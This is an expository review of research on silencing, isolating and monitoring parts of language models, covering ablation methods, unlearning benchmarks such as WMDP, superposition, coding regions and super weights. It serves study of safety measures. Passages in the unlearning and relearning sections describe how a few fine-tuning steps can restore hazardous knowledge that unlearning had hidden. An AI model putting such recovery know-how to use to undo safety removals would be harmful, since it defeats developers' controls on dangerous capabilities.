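# Silencing, isolating and monitoring parts of large neural networks

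## Parts of a neural network, and what it means to silence, isolate or monitor one

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and no programmer decides which of them will be used for biology and which for French. Researchers would still like to treat such a network as if it had parts. They want to switch off one ability, keep it where they can remove it, or see when it is in use, while everything else keeps working.

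The usual motive is that some knowledge has both good and bad uses. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. A developer who withholds the whole model therefore also withholds its benefits. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. If a developer wants a model to answer questions on school biology but not on advanced virology, then virology is the target capability, and school biology, along with everything else the model should still do, is the retained capability.

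This example is close to real experiments. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the target capability with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that covers harmless knowledge close to the dangerous kind. To measure the biology worth keeping, the researchers used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. They left out MMLU's virology and medical genomics questions because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The testers therefore choose the border between target and retained capabilities, and the network may not have a matching border inside it.

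### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Activations are numbers like these, which the network computes afresh for every input using fixed numbers called weights.

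Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after L layers as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from h(L). Because h(L) is a sum, a researcher can delete one term and continue the computation. The terms depend on one another, though, because each module takes the current state of the stream as its input. Deleting a term in layer 5 therefore changes the input to layer 6 and all later layers.

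An attention module contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens in the text and copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes W₂σ(W₁h), and a neuron is one unit in the middle of that formula. One row of W₁ turns the stream into a single number, the nonlinear function σ transforms that number (often by setting negative values to zero), and one column of W₂, scaled by the result, is added back into the stream. Setting the result to zero switches the neuron off. "Neuron" can also mean any single entry of any activation vector, as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes before adopting the MLP sense. Barez and colleagues report that attention mainly moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve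 facts. Even the tiny model that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained on children's stories in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), with 64 million weights, has 32 heads and 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's single MLP with many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. A learned part called the router picks the few experts that process each token.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can train and switch on or off separately while the base model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

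The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient is a measure of how the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own, and training uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

### Silencing, isolation and monitoring

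Silencing, or ablation, stops a component from contributing. A component is any part that researchers can act on separately, from a single weight to a whole layer, expert or adapter. To ablate one, they set its weights or output to zero or to an uninformative value, such as its average over many texts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating certain attention heads removes particular capabilities. Its purpose was localization, the search for the components on which a capability causally depends, which it distinguishes from unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge reliably. An ablation that is enough to show where a model stores its knowledge of virology may not remove that knowledge reliably.

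Isolation keeps a capability inside one component, so that there is something clean to silence later. The design of Roland and colleagues adds small modules beside the MLP of each layer and computes the layer's output as

h(out) = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

where E₁ is the ordinary MLP, the other E's are the added modules, and every m is a switch worth 0 or 1. Such a switch is a simple case of gating, control over whether a component takes part in a computation. During training, virology texts always update the virology module and update the shared weights only part of the time. The developer then sets that module's m to 0 for the public and to 1 for a vetted laboratory. Isolation by itself takes nothing away: with the switch at 1, the model can do virology.

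Monitoring a component means reading its activations without changing them. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to score the activations for a property such as "this exchange concerns dangerous virology". A probe is often just a weighted sum of the activations. The operator may block the answer when the score is high, but that is a separate step. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Researchers have to intervene on the component to find out whether the model uses that information.

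### Not running, not showing, not having

Setting a neuron's output to zero guarantees only that the neuron contributes nothing. The model may still answer virology questions, since other components may supply the same information. Even if it answers none of them, it may still hold the knowledge. Researchers easily confuse silencing a component, stopping a behavior and removing knowledge, and much of the disagreement about whether a method "works" comes from that confusion.

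*The WMDP Benchmark* fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using an unlearning technique called CUT, which pushes the activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where random guessing gives 25. Linear probes recovered the answers with little better than chance accuracy, and on a larger model an automated search for a prompt that would bring back the answer failed after 2,500 steps. However, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Lucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous capabilities in a model treated with RMU, a close relative of CUT, by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught it the hazardous material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights even though the model had stopped showing it.

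The best reference for a model that lacks certain knowledge is one that was never trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering the relevant texts out of the data. These models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. They still did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a model that "does not have" the knowledge lacks it in its weights but can still read and apply a text that supplies it.

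It is also hard to prove that a capability is gone. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm only that one is present, and Roland and colleagues expect that enough extra data would partly restore the target capability even in a filtered model. Any claim of removal is therefore best read as a claim about how much retraining it takes to recover a capability such as virology, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it.

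### Superposition, and why "the part that does virology" may not exist

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the network represents internally, for instance "this sentence is about a virus". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. When a feature is present with strength x, the activation vector contains x times a fixed vector. A layer of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more than n features by letting their directions overlap. The paper's smallest example is a network trained to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, spread out like the corners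 of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one also picks up about 31 per cent (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour's contribution. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere.

If a model stores virology in this way, no single neuron is dedicated to it. Each feature is spread over many neurons that also carry other features, so removing one feature can damage others. Monitoring also becomes harder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear reader recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear reader misses at least half the variation in each.

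Researchers have not settled how far large language models work like this. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that features at exactly right angles to each other would also produce such neurons if their directions did not line up with the neurons.

Other evidence suggests that something like parts does exist. Recent studies, summarised in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), find small fractions of a model's weights whose removal impairs one capability but largely spares general language ability. However, any particular map of these parts is hard to verify. *LACUNA* (2026) observes that nobody has an independent record of which weights hold which knowledge, so checking one localization method against another measures only whether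 they agree. Even a correct map may not be enough to choose an edit. In a controlled experiment in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers planted information in a model and could accurately identify where it was stored, but the location did not predict which edit would remove it better.

### Four checks

The obvious way to check whether the targeted ability has fallen is to measure accuracy on virology questions, but a model can answer some multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version of the test they hid the options and scored each answer separately.

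Collateral damage is any loss of a capability the model was meant to keep, and it tends to be worst in subjects closest to the target. After CUT, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent and its college biology score held up, but its performance on introductory virology fell along with its performance on advanced virology, which the overall score alone would have hidden. Tests of knowledge can also miss damage to fluency, so researchers also measure perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). In *SCALPEL* (2026), removing translation from a small Llama model lowered translation accuracy from 82.5 to 57.5 per cent and left perplexity at about 11, while removing "language generation" raised perplexity from 11 to over 50.

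In the extreme case, the intervention disables the whole model, so that its text stops making sense or its scores on unrelated tests drop towards chance. LLMU, one of the older unlearning methods that *The WMDP Benchmark* tried, cut Zephyr-7B's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible score, while accuracy on WMDP-Bio only fell from 65.5 to 59.5. If accuracy on WMDP-Bio had collapsed too, that would not have shown that the model had lost knowledge of biology in particular. Shilov and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method, since a generally degraded model will also predict biology texts badly. A fair way to compare two models is to match their loss on the retained material and then see which does worse on the target.

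A matched control shows whether the choice of component mattered. The researcher ablates or edits the same amount of the network elsewhere and looks for the same effect. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), for example, compared its chosen MLPs with an equal number picked at random. Without such a comparison, a drop in virology performance may mean only that the network is fragile. Results so far conflict. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), unlearning studies report that located components do far better than random ones, but its own comparison contradicts this. It suggests that those studies target facts, which depend mainly on MLPs, whereas skills that depend on attention use circuits that change a lot during further training. If that is right, virology is one of the easier targets for unlearning.

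The relearning test checks whether a little training brings the target back. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers retrain the model on 10 or 30 per cent of the target data and test it on the rest. A model that also recovers the questions it was not retrained on must have kept them, rather than learned them anew. A second version retrains on 1,000 everyday instructions unrelated to the target. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at the same starting accuracy, because the size of the recovery means little when they start from different scores.

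The most informative comparison is again with a model that never learned the material. Shilov and colleagues removed general biology from models of 254 million weights, then measured how many tokens of biology text it took to retrain them to match an ordinary model. It took 13 million tokens after RMU. When they instead confined biology to chosen weights during training and then zeroed those weights, retraining took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data.

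Monitoring needs modified versions of these checks, because a probe removes nothing from the model. The probe's score should rise on virology and stay low on school biology, where every false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer. A probe trained on shuffled labels should fail, and the real probe should still work after the developer fine-tunes the model.

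## Finding the part that carries a capability and switching it off

To silence a capability in a trained model, researchers choose a kind of component, score every candidate for its importance to that capability, ablate the top scorers, and then ablate a matched control. Published results vary on how well this works, and much of the variation comes from the choice of component and control.

Coarse components are few enough to test one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Individual weights number in the billions, so researchers rank them with a formula instead of testing each one.

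### What to put in place of the missing output

The layers above an ablated head still read the residual stream, so the researcher has to choose what replaces the head's output.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to remove its information, but zero is often not a neutral value. If the output normally stays close to 5 and moves slightly with the text, 0 is an extreme value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such a zero can act as a strong signal to the components that receive it. An unimportant component may then look important because ablating it disrupts later layers. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason and had to keep more components to preserve good performance.

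Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes only the information that varies within the set. If the set consists of Python programs, the average still carries the information that the text is Python, so the ablation tests only how the component helps tell one program from another. To silence coding as a whole, a researcher needs a reference set that includes ordinary prose.

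Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output from a run on some other text. The inserted value is therefore always one the component really produces, which an average may not be. For example, a component that outputs −5 and 5 equally often has an average of 0, which it never outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling "probably the most principled" choice for this reason. Resampling also takes more work, because each copied value carries some of the other text's content, so researchers have to average the effect over many copies. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead inserts a constant fitted to minimize the damage the ablation does.

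In practice, the choice between zeros and means can make only a modest difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating five attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B depends on for mathematics lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held with both. Later layers may partly make up for the loss whichever value the researcher inserts.

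### Ranking the candidates

The most direct way to score a head is to measure the damage from ablating it. A greedy search ablates the heads one at a time, keeps the most damaging one switched off, and repeats. Finding five heads among 1,024 this way takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

Activation patching shows where the information for one particular answer sits. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate a version called Causal Tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then run the noised prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with the values from the clean run:

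tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised prompt, one place restored) − p(Seattle | noised prompt)

Restoring a component's activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. A large effect means that the restored activations carried the fact at that point in the computation. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from a corrupted run into a clean one, to test whether the answer depends on the component.

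Patching takes a separate run for every component, so Li and Subramani used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference between each component's clean and corrupted activations by the average gradient of the result with respect to that component's activation, taken over several points between the two inputs.

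A similar product, |θ × ∂L/∂θ|, ranks individual weights, where θ is the weight, L is the loss and ∂L/∂θ is the gradient. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value, so the product estimates how much the loss would change. The estimate is good for a small change to one weight, but researchers use it to pick millions of weights and delete them all at once, which is a much larger change than the approximation is designed for.

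These shortcuts give inconsistent results. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, a related method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. They measured overlap as the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, the two methods' sets of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the formula changed the selected components more than changing the task did, so a high score is only a reason to try ablating a component.

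### Searching the heads in groups

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* gets round the cost of the greedy search by ablating heads in random groups. If accuracy on mathematics drops whenever a group includes one particular head, a regression can pick that head out without anyone ever having tested it alone. The researchers write the measurements as

y = Φx + ε

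Each row of Φ lists which heads were off in one run, y holds the accuracies, x holds the unknown effect of each head, and ε is everything the regression leaves out. There are far more heads than runs, so ordinary regression has no unique answer. The researchers use Lasso, a regression that penalises non-zero effects and so sets most of them to zero. This works only if few heads matter for the task and the effects of ablating several heads roughly add up. The number of runs needed then grows roughly as k log(N/k), where k is the number of heads that matter and N is the total number of heads.

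The GSM8K experiment on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 runs, each with 2 per cent of the heads (about 20) switched off, so each head was off in only about two runs. Switching off the five heads found this way lowered the model's score by 48.4 points, against 55.4 for the greedy search, which took 5,120 evaluations. Over three random seeds, the average drop was 40.6 points, while the average score on four general tests fell by 1.0. Switching off five heads picked at random lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a spread about as large.

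Two further results suggest that these heads perform mathematics. Switching off the heads found with GSM8K also lowers the model's score on plain arithmetic by 60 points, so their role is not limited to the format of one test. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified two of the heads, which together account for a drop of about 35 points, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

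The method can find an effective set of heads, but it often misses the heads with the largest individual effects. With 100 runs, it recovered only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when the researchers ablated each head singly, and with 300 runs it recovered about half. The effect of removing heads also varies by capability and model. Removing the top five coding heads lowered scores on MBPP, a test of short programming problems, by 11.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 49.0 points for Qwen-2.5-3B. The heads are necessary but not sufficient, since performance was poor when the researchers kept the task's heads and ablated most of the others.

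The selectivity is also partly due to a filter, because the researchers excluded "universal heads", which matter for nearly everything. Switching off one of these, in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowers scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests, and the model tends to repeat itself. Anyone building a switch for one capability would make the same exclusion, but without it the search also returns heads that are not specialised.

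The researchers also tried the method on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, with much weaker results. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the methods they tried lowered the score much. In two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head lowered scores on both WMDP and the general exam MMLU to chance, while scores on other language tests held up. The researchers suggest that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. Without the MMLU score, the ablation would have seemed to remove knowledge of dangerous biology.

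### Another task's components as the control

Li and Subramani looked for circuits, the sets of components causally responsible for a task, in five models and six tasks ranging from addition to school science questions. They took the top-scoring 10 per cent of components for each of 1,000 examples, and defined the task's circuit as the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. This comparison cannot show that the circuit matters more to its own task than to other tasks, so they tested that separately.

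They then compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference was 0.7 points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under relevance patching, so removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much as removing the task's own. The circuits shared most of their MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

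Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points under EAP-IG, but they changed from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only 3.9 per cent of an example's circuit, compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and blocks. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in only one model, behaved much like neurons.

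The two studies examined different components, so this result need not contradict the search over heads. The head search leaves out MLP blocks and discards universal heads, and tasks tend to share both. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's, they removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, which fits the finding of specialised arithmetic heads. For the remaining tasks, ablating such components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Arithmetic may be easier to localize than most capabilities.

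### A coding region made of single weights

*Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* takes the search down to individual weights. The researchers scored every weight in the transformer layers twice, once on code and once on general text, with the formula

I(θ) = Σ_d | θ × Σ_{x in d} ∂L(x)/∂θ |

where d runs over languages and x over the texts in each. The code came in ten programming languages, and the general text was Wikipedia in six natural languages. Within one language, texts that pull a weight in opposite directions cancel out. Because the absolute value comes before the outer sum, different languages cannot cancel one another.

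The coding region is the difference between two sets:

R = top_k(I_code) \ top_k(I_general)

The method selects the fraction k of weights that score highest on code, then drops any that are also in the top fraction k for general text. The remaining weights form the region. At k = 0.5%, the region in Llama-3.1-8B has about 24 million weights, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the model. The researchers set them all to zero. For the matched control, they zeroed weights outside the region, with the same number in each weight matrix and the same distribution of magnitudes.

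They measured coding with HumanEval, 164 Python problems that each require the model to write a working program. They had left Python out of the code used to find the region, so any effect on HumanEval has to come from weights that several programming languages share. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short text. All scores in the table are percentages except perplexity, where lower is better.

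| Model, at k = 0.5% | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| – coding region off | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| – matched control off | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B, intact | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| – coding region off | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| – matched control off | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
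| Llama-3.2-3B, intact | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
| – coding region off | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| – matched control off | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

Coding scores fell to exactly zero in all three models, while the controls kept most of their coding ability. This is a strong result by the first and third of the four checks. The results for the capabilities that should have been retained are weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 63.5 points, more than three quarters of its original value, while the control lowered it by only 7. The loss in mathematics therefore comes from removing these particular weights, so the ablation was not selective in this model. It also raised perplexity by 84 per cent, against 14 per cent for the control.

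Mistral-7B looks different. It lost 22 points on GSM8K with the region switched off and 15 with the control, so only 7 points are attributable to the choice of weights. Even those 7 are uncertain, because the control's scores were 43.5, 52.0, 39.0 and 34.5 as it grew from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the study reports a single run for each. Such large swings between neighbouring settings could easily hide or create a 7-point gap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the loss was 13 points with the region switched off and 5 with the control.

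The researchers describe the region as "code-biased rather than code-exclusive", which is fair. This is largely because the set difference excludes from the region only weights that also rank high for Wikipedia text, so a weight that serves both code and mathematics can remain. An obvious next experiment would be to add mathematics to the comparison texts, though deleting the region might then no longer reduce coding performance to zero.

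The tests may also exaggerate the contrast. HumanEval and GSM8K require long, exact answers that one mistake can spoil, while HellaSwag only requires choosing between options. Some of the damage could therefore be a general loss of precision in long outputs. This cannot explain all of the damage, because Llama-3.2-3B kept four fifths of its GSM8K score while its coding score fell to zero.

### After quantization, pruning and LoRA

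Developers often alter a model before they release it. To make it cheaper to run, they may quantize it, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, or prune it, which sets some of the weights to zero. A region that carried a capability in the original model might no longer carry it after such changes. The researchers tested this on three models with three methods of 4-bit quantization, three methods of pruning 30 per cent of the weights, and LoRA fine-tuning, making 21 combinations.

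For the LoRA test, the researchers fully fine-tuned one model on 500 general instructions and trained a sister model on the same instructions with LoRA. They located the region in the first model, then ablated the same weights in the second.

Ablating the old region still reduced HumanEval scores to zero or close to it in nearly every combination, and in the LoRA version of Mistral-7B it left less than a tenth of the score. The controls kept between 60.9 and 115 per cent of the score.

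Yet when the researchers repeated the search on the altered models, they found a rather different set of weights. Only 22.4 to 73.0 per cent of the original region reappeared, whereas repeating the search on an unaltered model with fresh texts recovered at least 92.7 per cent on average. Switching off the weights common to both regions did the most damage in 20 of the 21 combinations. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B after pruning by weight size, which had the smallest overlap. Switching off the common weights alone reduced the HumanEval score to zero in only four combinations.

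A developer who has located a coding region could therefore probably compress the model without searching for the region again, at least at these moderate settings. The experiment does not test whether the model could relearn coding after the region is ablated. The LoRA training came before the ablation and used general instructions that were not meant to restore coding.

### Heads whose removal helps

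Some of those controls scored above 100 per cent, meaning that the model coded slightly better with random weights missing. That could be noise, but ablation can also improve scores more systematically. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for small groups of heads whose removal raises a model's score without further training. They ablated each head alone on a discovery set, kept the ten most promising, and tried every combination of up to three. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search.

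Scores improved for all 12 pairings of three models with four tasks. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, gained the most, going from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent on arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on MBPP. Other gains were small. SmolLM3's 1.6 points on MBPP, for example, represent eight more correct answers out of 500. In the main results, the researchers measured each gain only on the task for which they chose the heads, so other capabilities may have got worse.

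Their theoretical model shows how that could happen. A tiny attention model with three heads learns two tasks that share an input U. Task A's answer depends only on another input, V, while task B's answer is aU + cW. The model cannot adjust its use of U to the task, so training gives U a coefficient of a/2 on both, which leaves a squared error of a²/4 on each. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each input in a single head. The head that carries U carries neither V nor W with probability 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3). In that case, removing the head reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B from a²/4 to a².

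The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers do not claim that it explains the gains in real language models. But it shows that a perfectly trained network can contain a part whose removal would improve performance on one task. A higher score on a retained task after an ablation therefore does not necessarily mean that the ablation was clean.

### Where a fact is found and where to edit it

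The oldest objection to this approach is that knowing where a model holds something may not help anyone change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact by Causal Tracing, then used ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix in an MLP, to make the model give a false answer. They repeated the edit at several layers. If location mattered, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing had found the fact.

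The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to silencing, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. Their experiments cover only short factual statements in English and models of up to 6 billion weights.

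They suggest that information builds up gradually across the layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Later work has extended the objection. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined 16 heads that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. With the original, rule-of-thumb edit, these heads looked very different from 16 random ones. With edits optimized for each set, however, the random heads often did just as well. A successful edit at the chosen heads is therefore no evidence that truthfulness is located there. *Storage Is Not Strategy* also supports Hase and colleagues, because even the true location of planted information did not predict which edit worked better.

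*Mechanistic Unlearning*, the main reply, argues that the objection depends on how researchers locate the components. Some methods pick out the components that turn a fact into the required form of answer, because those have the most direct effect on the output. Editing them can fail when someone asks for the fact in another form. The researchers instead edited the MLPs where the model first looks up the fact, so that the information would not enter the residual stream in any form, and these edits proved more robust. The two positions are partly compatible, because Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changes the answer, including answers to paraphrased prompts, but not how well it withstands retraining. An override in another layer can pass their tests and leave the original fact in place.

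The objection is weaker against the compressed-sensing search, which ranks heads by the damage that ablating them causes, and so measures the effect by carrying out the intervention. The objection applies more directly to tracing and gradient scores, which predict the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it.

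## Why switching off one part can harm others or have no effect

Ablation can fail by damaging capabilities the model was meant to keep, which lowers scores on tests of those capabilities or raises perplexity. It can also fail because later parts of the network make up for the missing output, so the score barely changes, just as it would if the component had never mattered.

### Three features in two dimensions

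A layer with two dimensions can store three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A researcher can remove feature 1 by projecting it out, which means deleting the part of every activation vector that lies along f₁. Here, this sets the first coordinate to zero. The removal works, because anything that reads along f₁ then reads zero. But it also changes the other two directions to (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), which are 13 per cent shorter than before and now point in opposite directions.

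The change of direction does more harm than the loss of length. Suppose that a later layer reads feature 2 by taking the dot product of the activation vector with f₂, and that the three features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃. The reading changes as follows:

before: a₂ − 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₃

after: 0.75a₂ − 0.75a₃

When feature 2 occurs alone, its reading falls by a quarter, and the later layer may still work. When features 2 and 3 occur together at equal strength, feature 2's reading falls to zero. Together they produce the vector (−1, 0), which lies along the axis of f₁, so the projection deletes it even though feature 1 is absent.

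How much this matters depends on how often features 2 and 3 occur together and on how much their directions overlap. If two unit directions have a cosine of c, projecting one out leaves the other with √(1 − c²) of its length. This is 0.87 for directions 120 degrees apart (c = −0.5) and 0.995 for c = 0.1. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so most overlaps can be small. But a capability such as coding involves many features, and the small losses from projecting them out add up. If 25 mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.1 with the same other feature, projecting them all out leaves that feature with 0.87 of its length.

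### Can any set of weights be clean?

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, turn this kind of overlap into a general claim. They argue that no subset of a model's weights can isolate a target capability from its general features. Because superposition makes some directions overlap, they treat each row of a weight matrix as a mixture:

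W(row) = Σ c·f over target features + Σ c·f over all other features

Chen and colleagues hold that the second sum is never zero, so changing the weights for the target always disturbs something else.

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap. But the deleted feature may not be one of them, so superposition alone doesn't show that deleting it will harm others. For example, a network could represent four features in three dimensions, with feature 1 on its own axis and the other three 120 degrees apart in the plane perpendicular to it. Deleting feature 1 would leave the other three unchanged.

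Chen and colleagues also don't estimate how large the disturbance would be. Elsewhere in the same derivation, they assume that the weights that matter for a task are coupled mainly to that task's features, which would make the remaining coupling small. Their experiments compare ways of fine-tuning a model on 14 tasks without degrading its general abilities. This can show that one training method beats another, but not that a clean set of weights is impossible.

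Finding one set of components that can be deleted without harming other capabilities would refute the claim that no such set exists, but no number of failed searches would prove it. The searches so far suggest only that separation is a matter of degree, which varies between capabilities. Deleting the coding region of Llama-3.1-8B badly damaged its mathematics, whereas deleting the components specific to addition did much less harm to other capabilities.

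### Single weights that the whole model needs

Switching off some components harms many abilities because almost everything the model does depends on them. Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting a single weight could raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. They found these "super weights" in the second matrix of the MLP, where they produce extremely large activations.

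Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They took five models and zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, which wrecked all five. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because a badly damaged model can still rank four fixed answers fairly well. In the smaller OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold and the ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7 to 27.0 per cent, close to chance.

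Super weights are not specific to any subject. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in each of 1,000 text samples. A search for virology weights that scored candidates only by their effect on virology could therefore rank a super weight first, just as the search over heads finds universal heads.

Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that super weights are not universal, because zeroing candidate weights in five other models had no measurable effect. However, they chose the candidates by size, while Yu and colleagues had looked for activation spikes. The result shows that a very large weight need not be a super weight, but those five models may still have super weights elsewhere.

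The weights that a model depends on are also poor ones to train. Training only the largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and freezing the rest reduced both OLMo models to chance on ARC-Easy. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same MLP matrices instead raised OLMo-1B's score to 64.2 per cent.

### Removing memorized text and losing arithmetic

Language models can recite passages of their training data word for word, which raises privacy and copyright problems. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this recitation without using a list of passages to forget.

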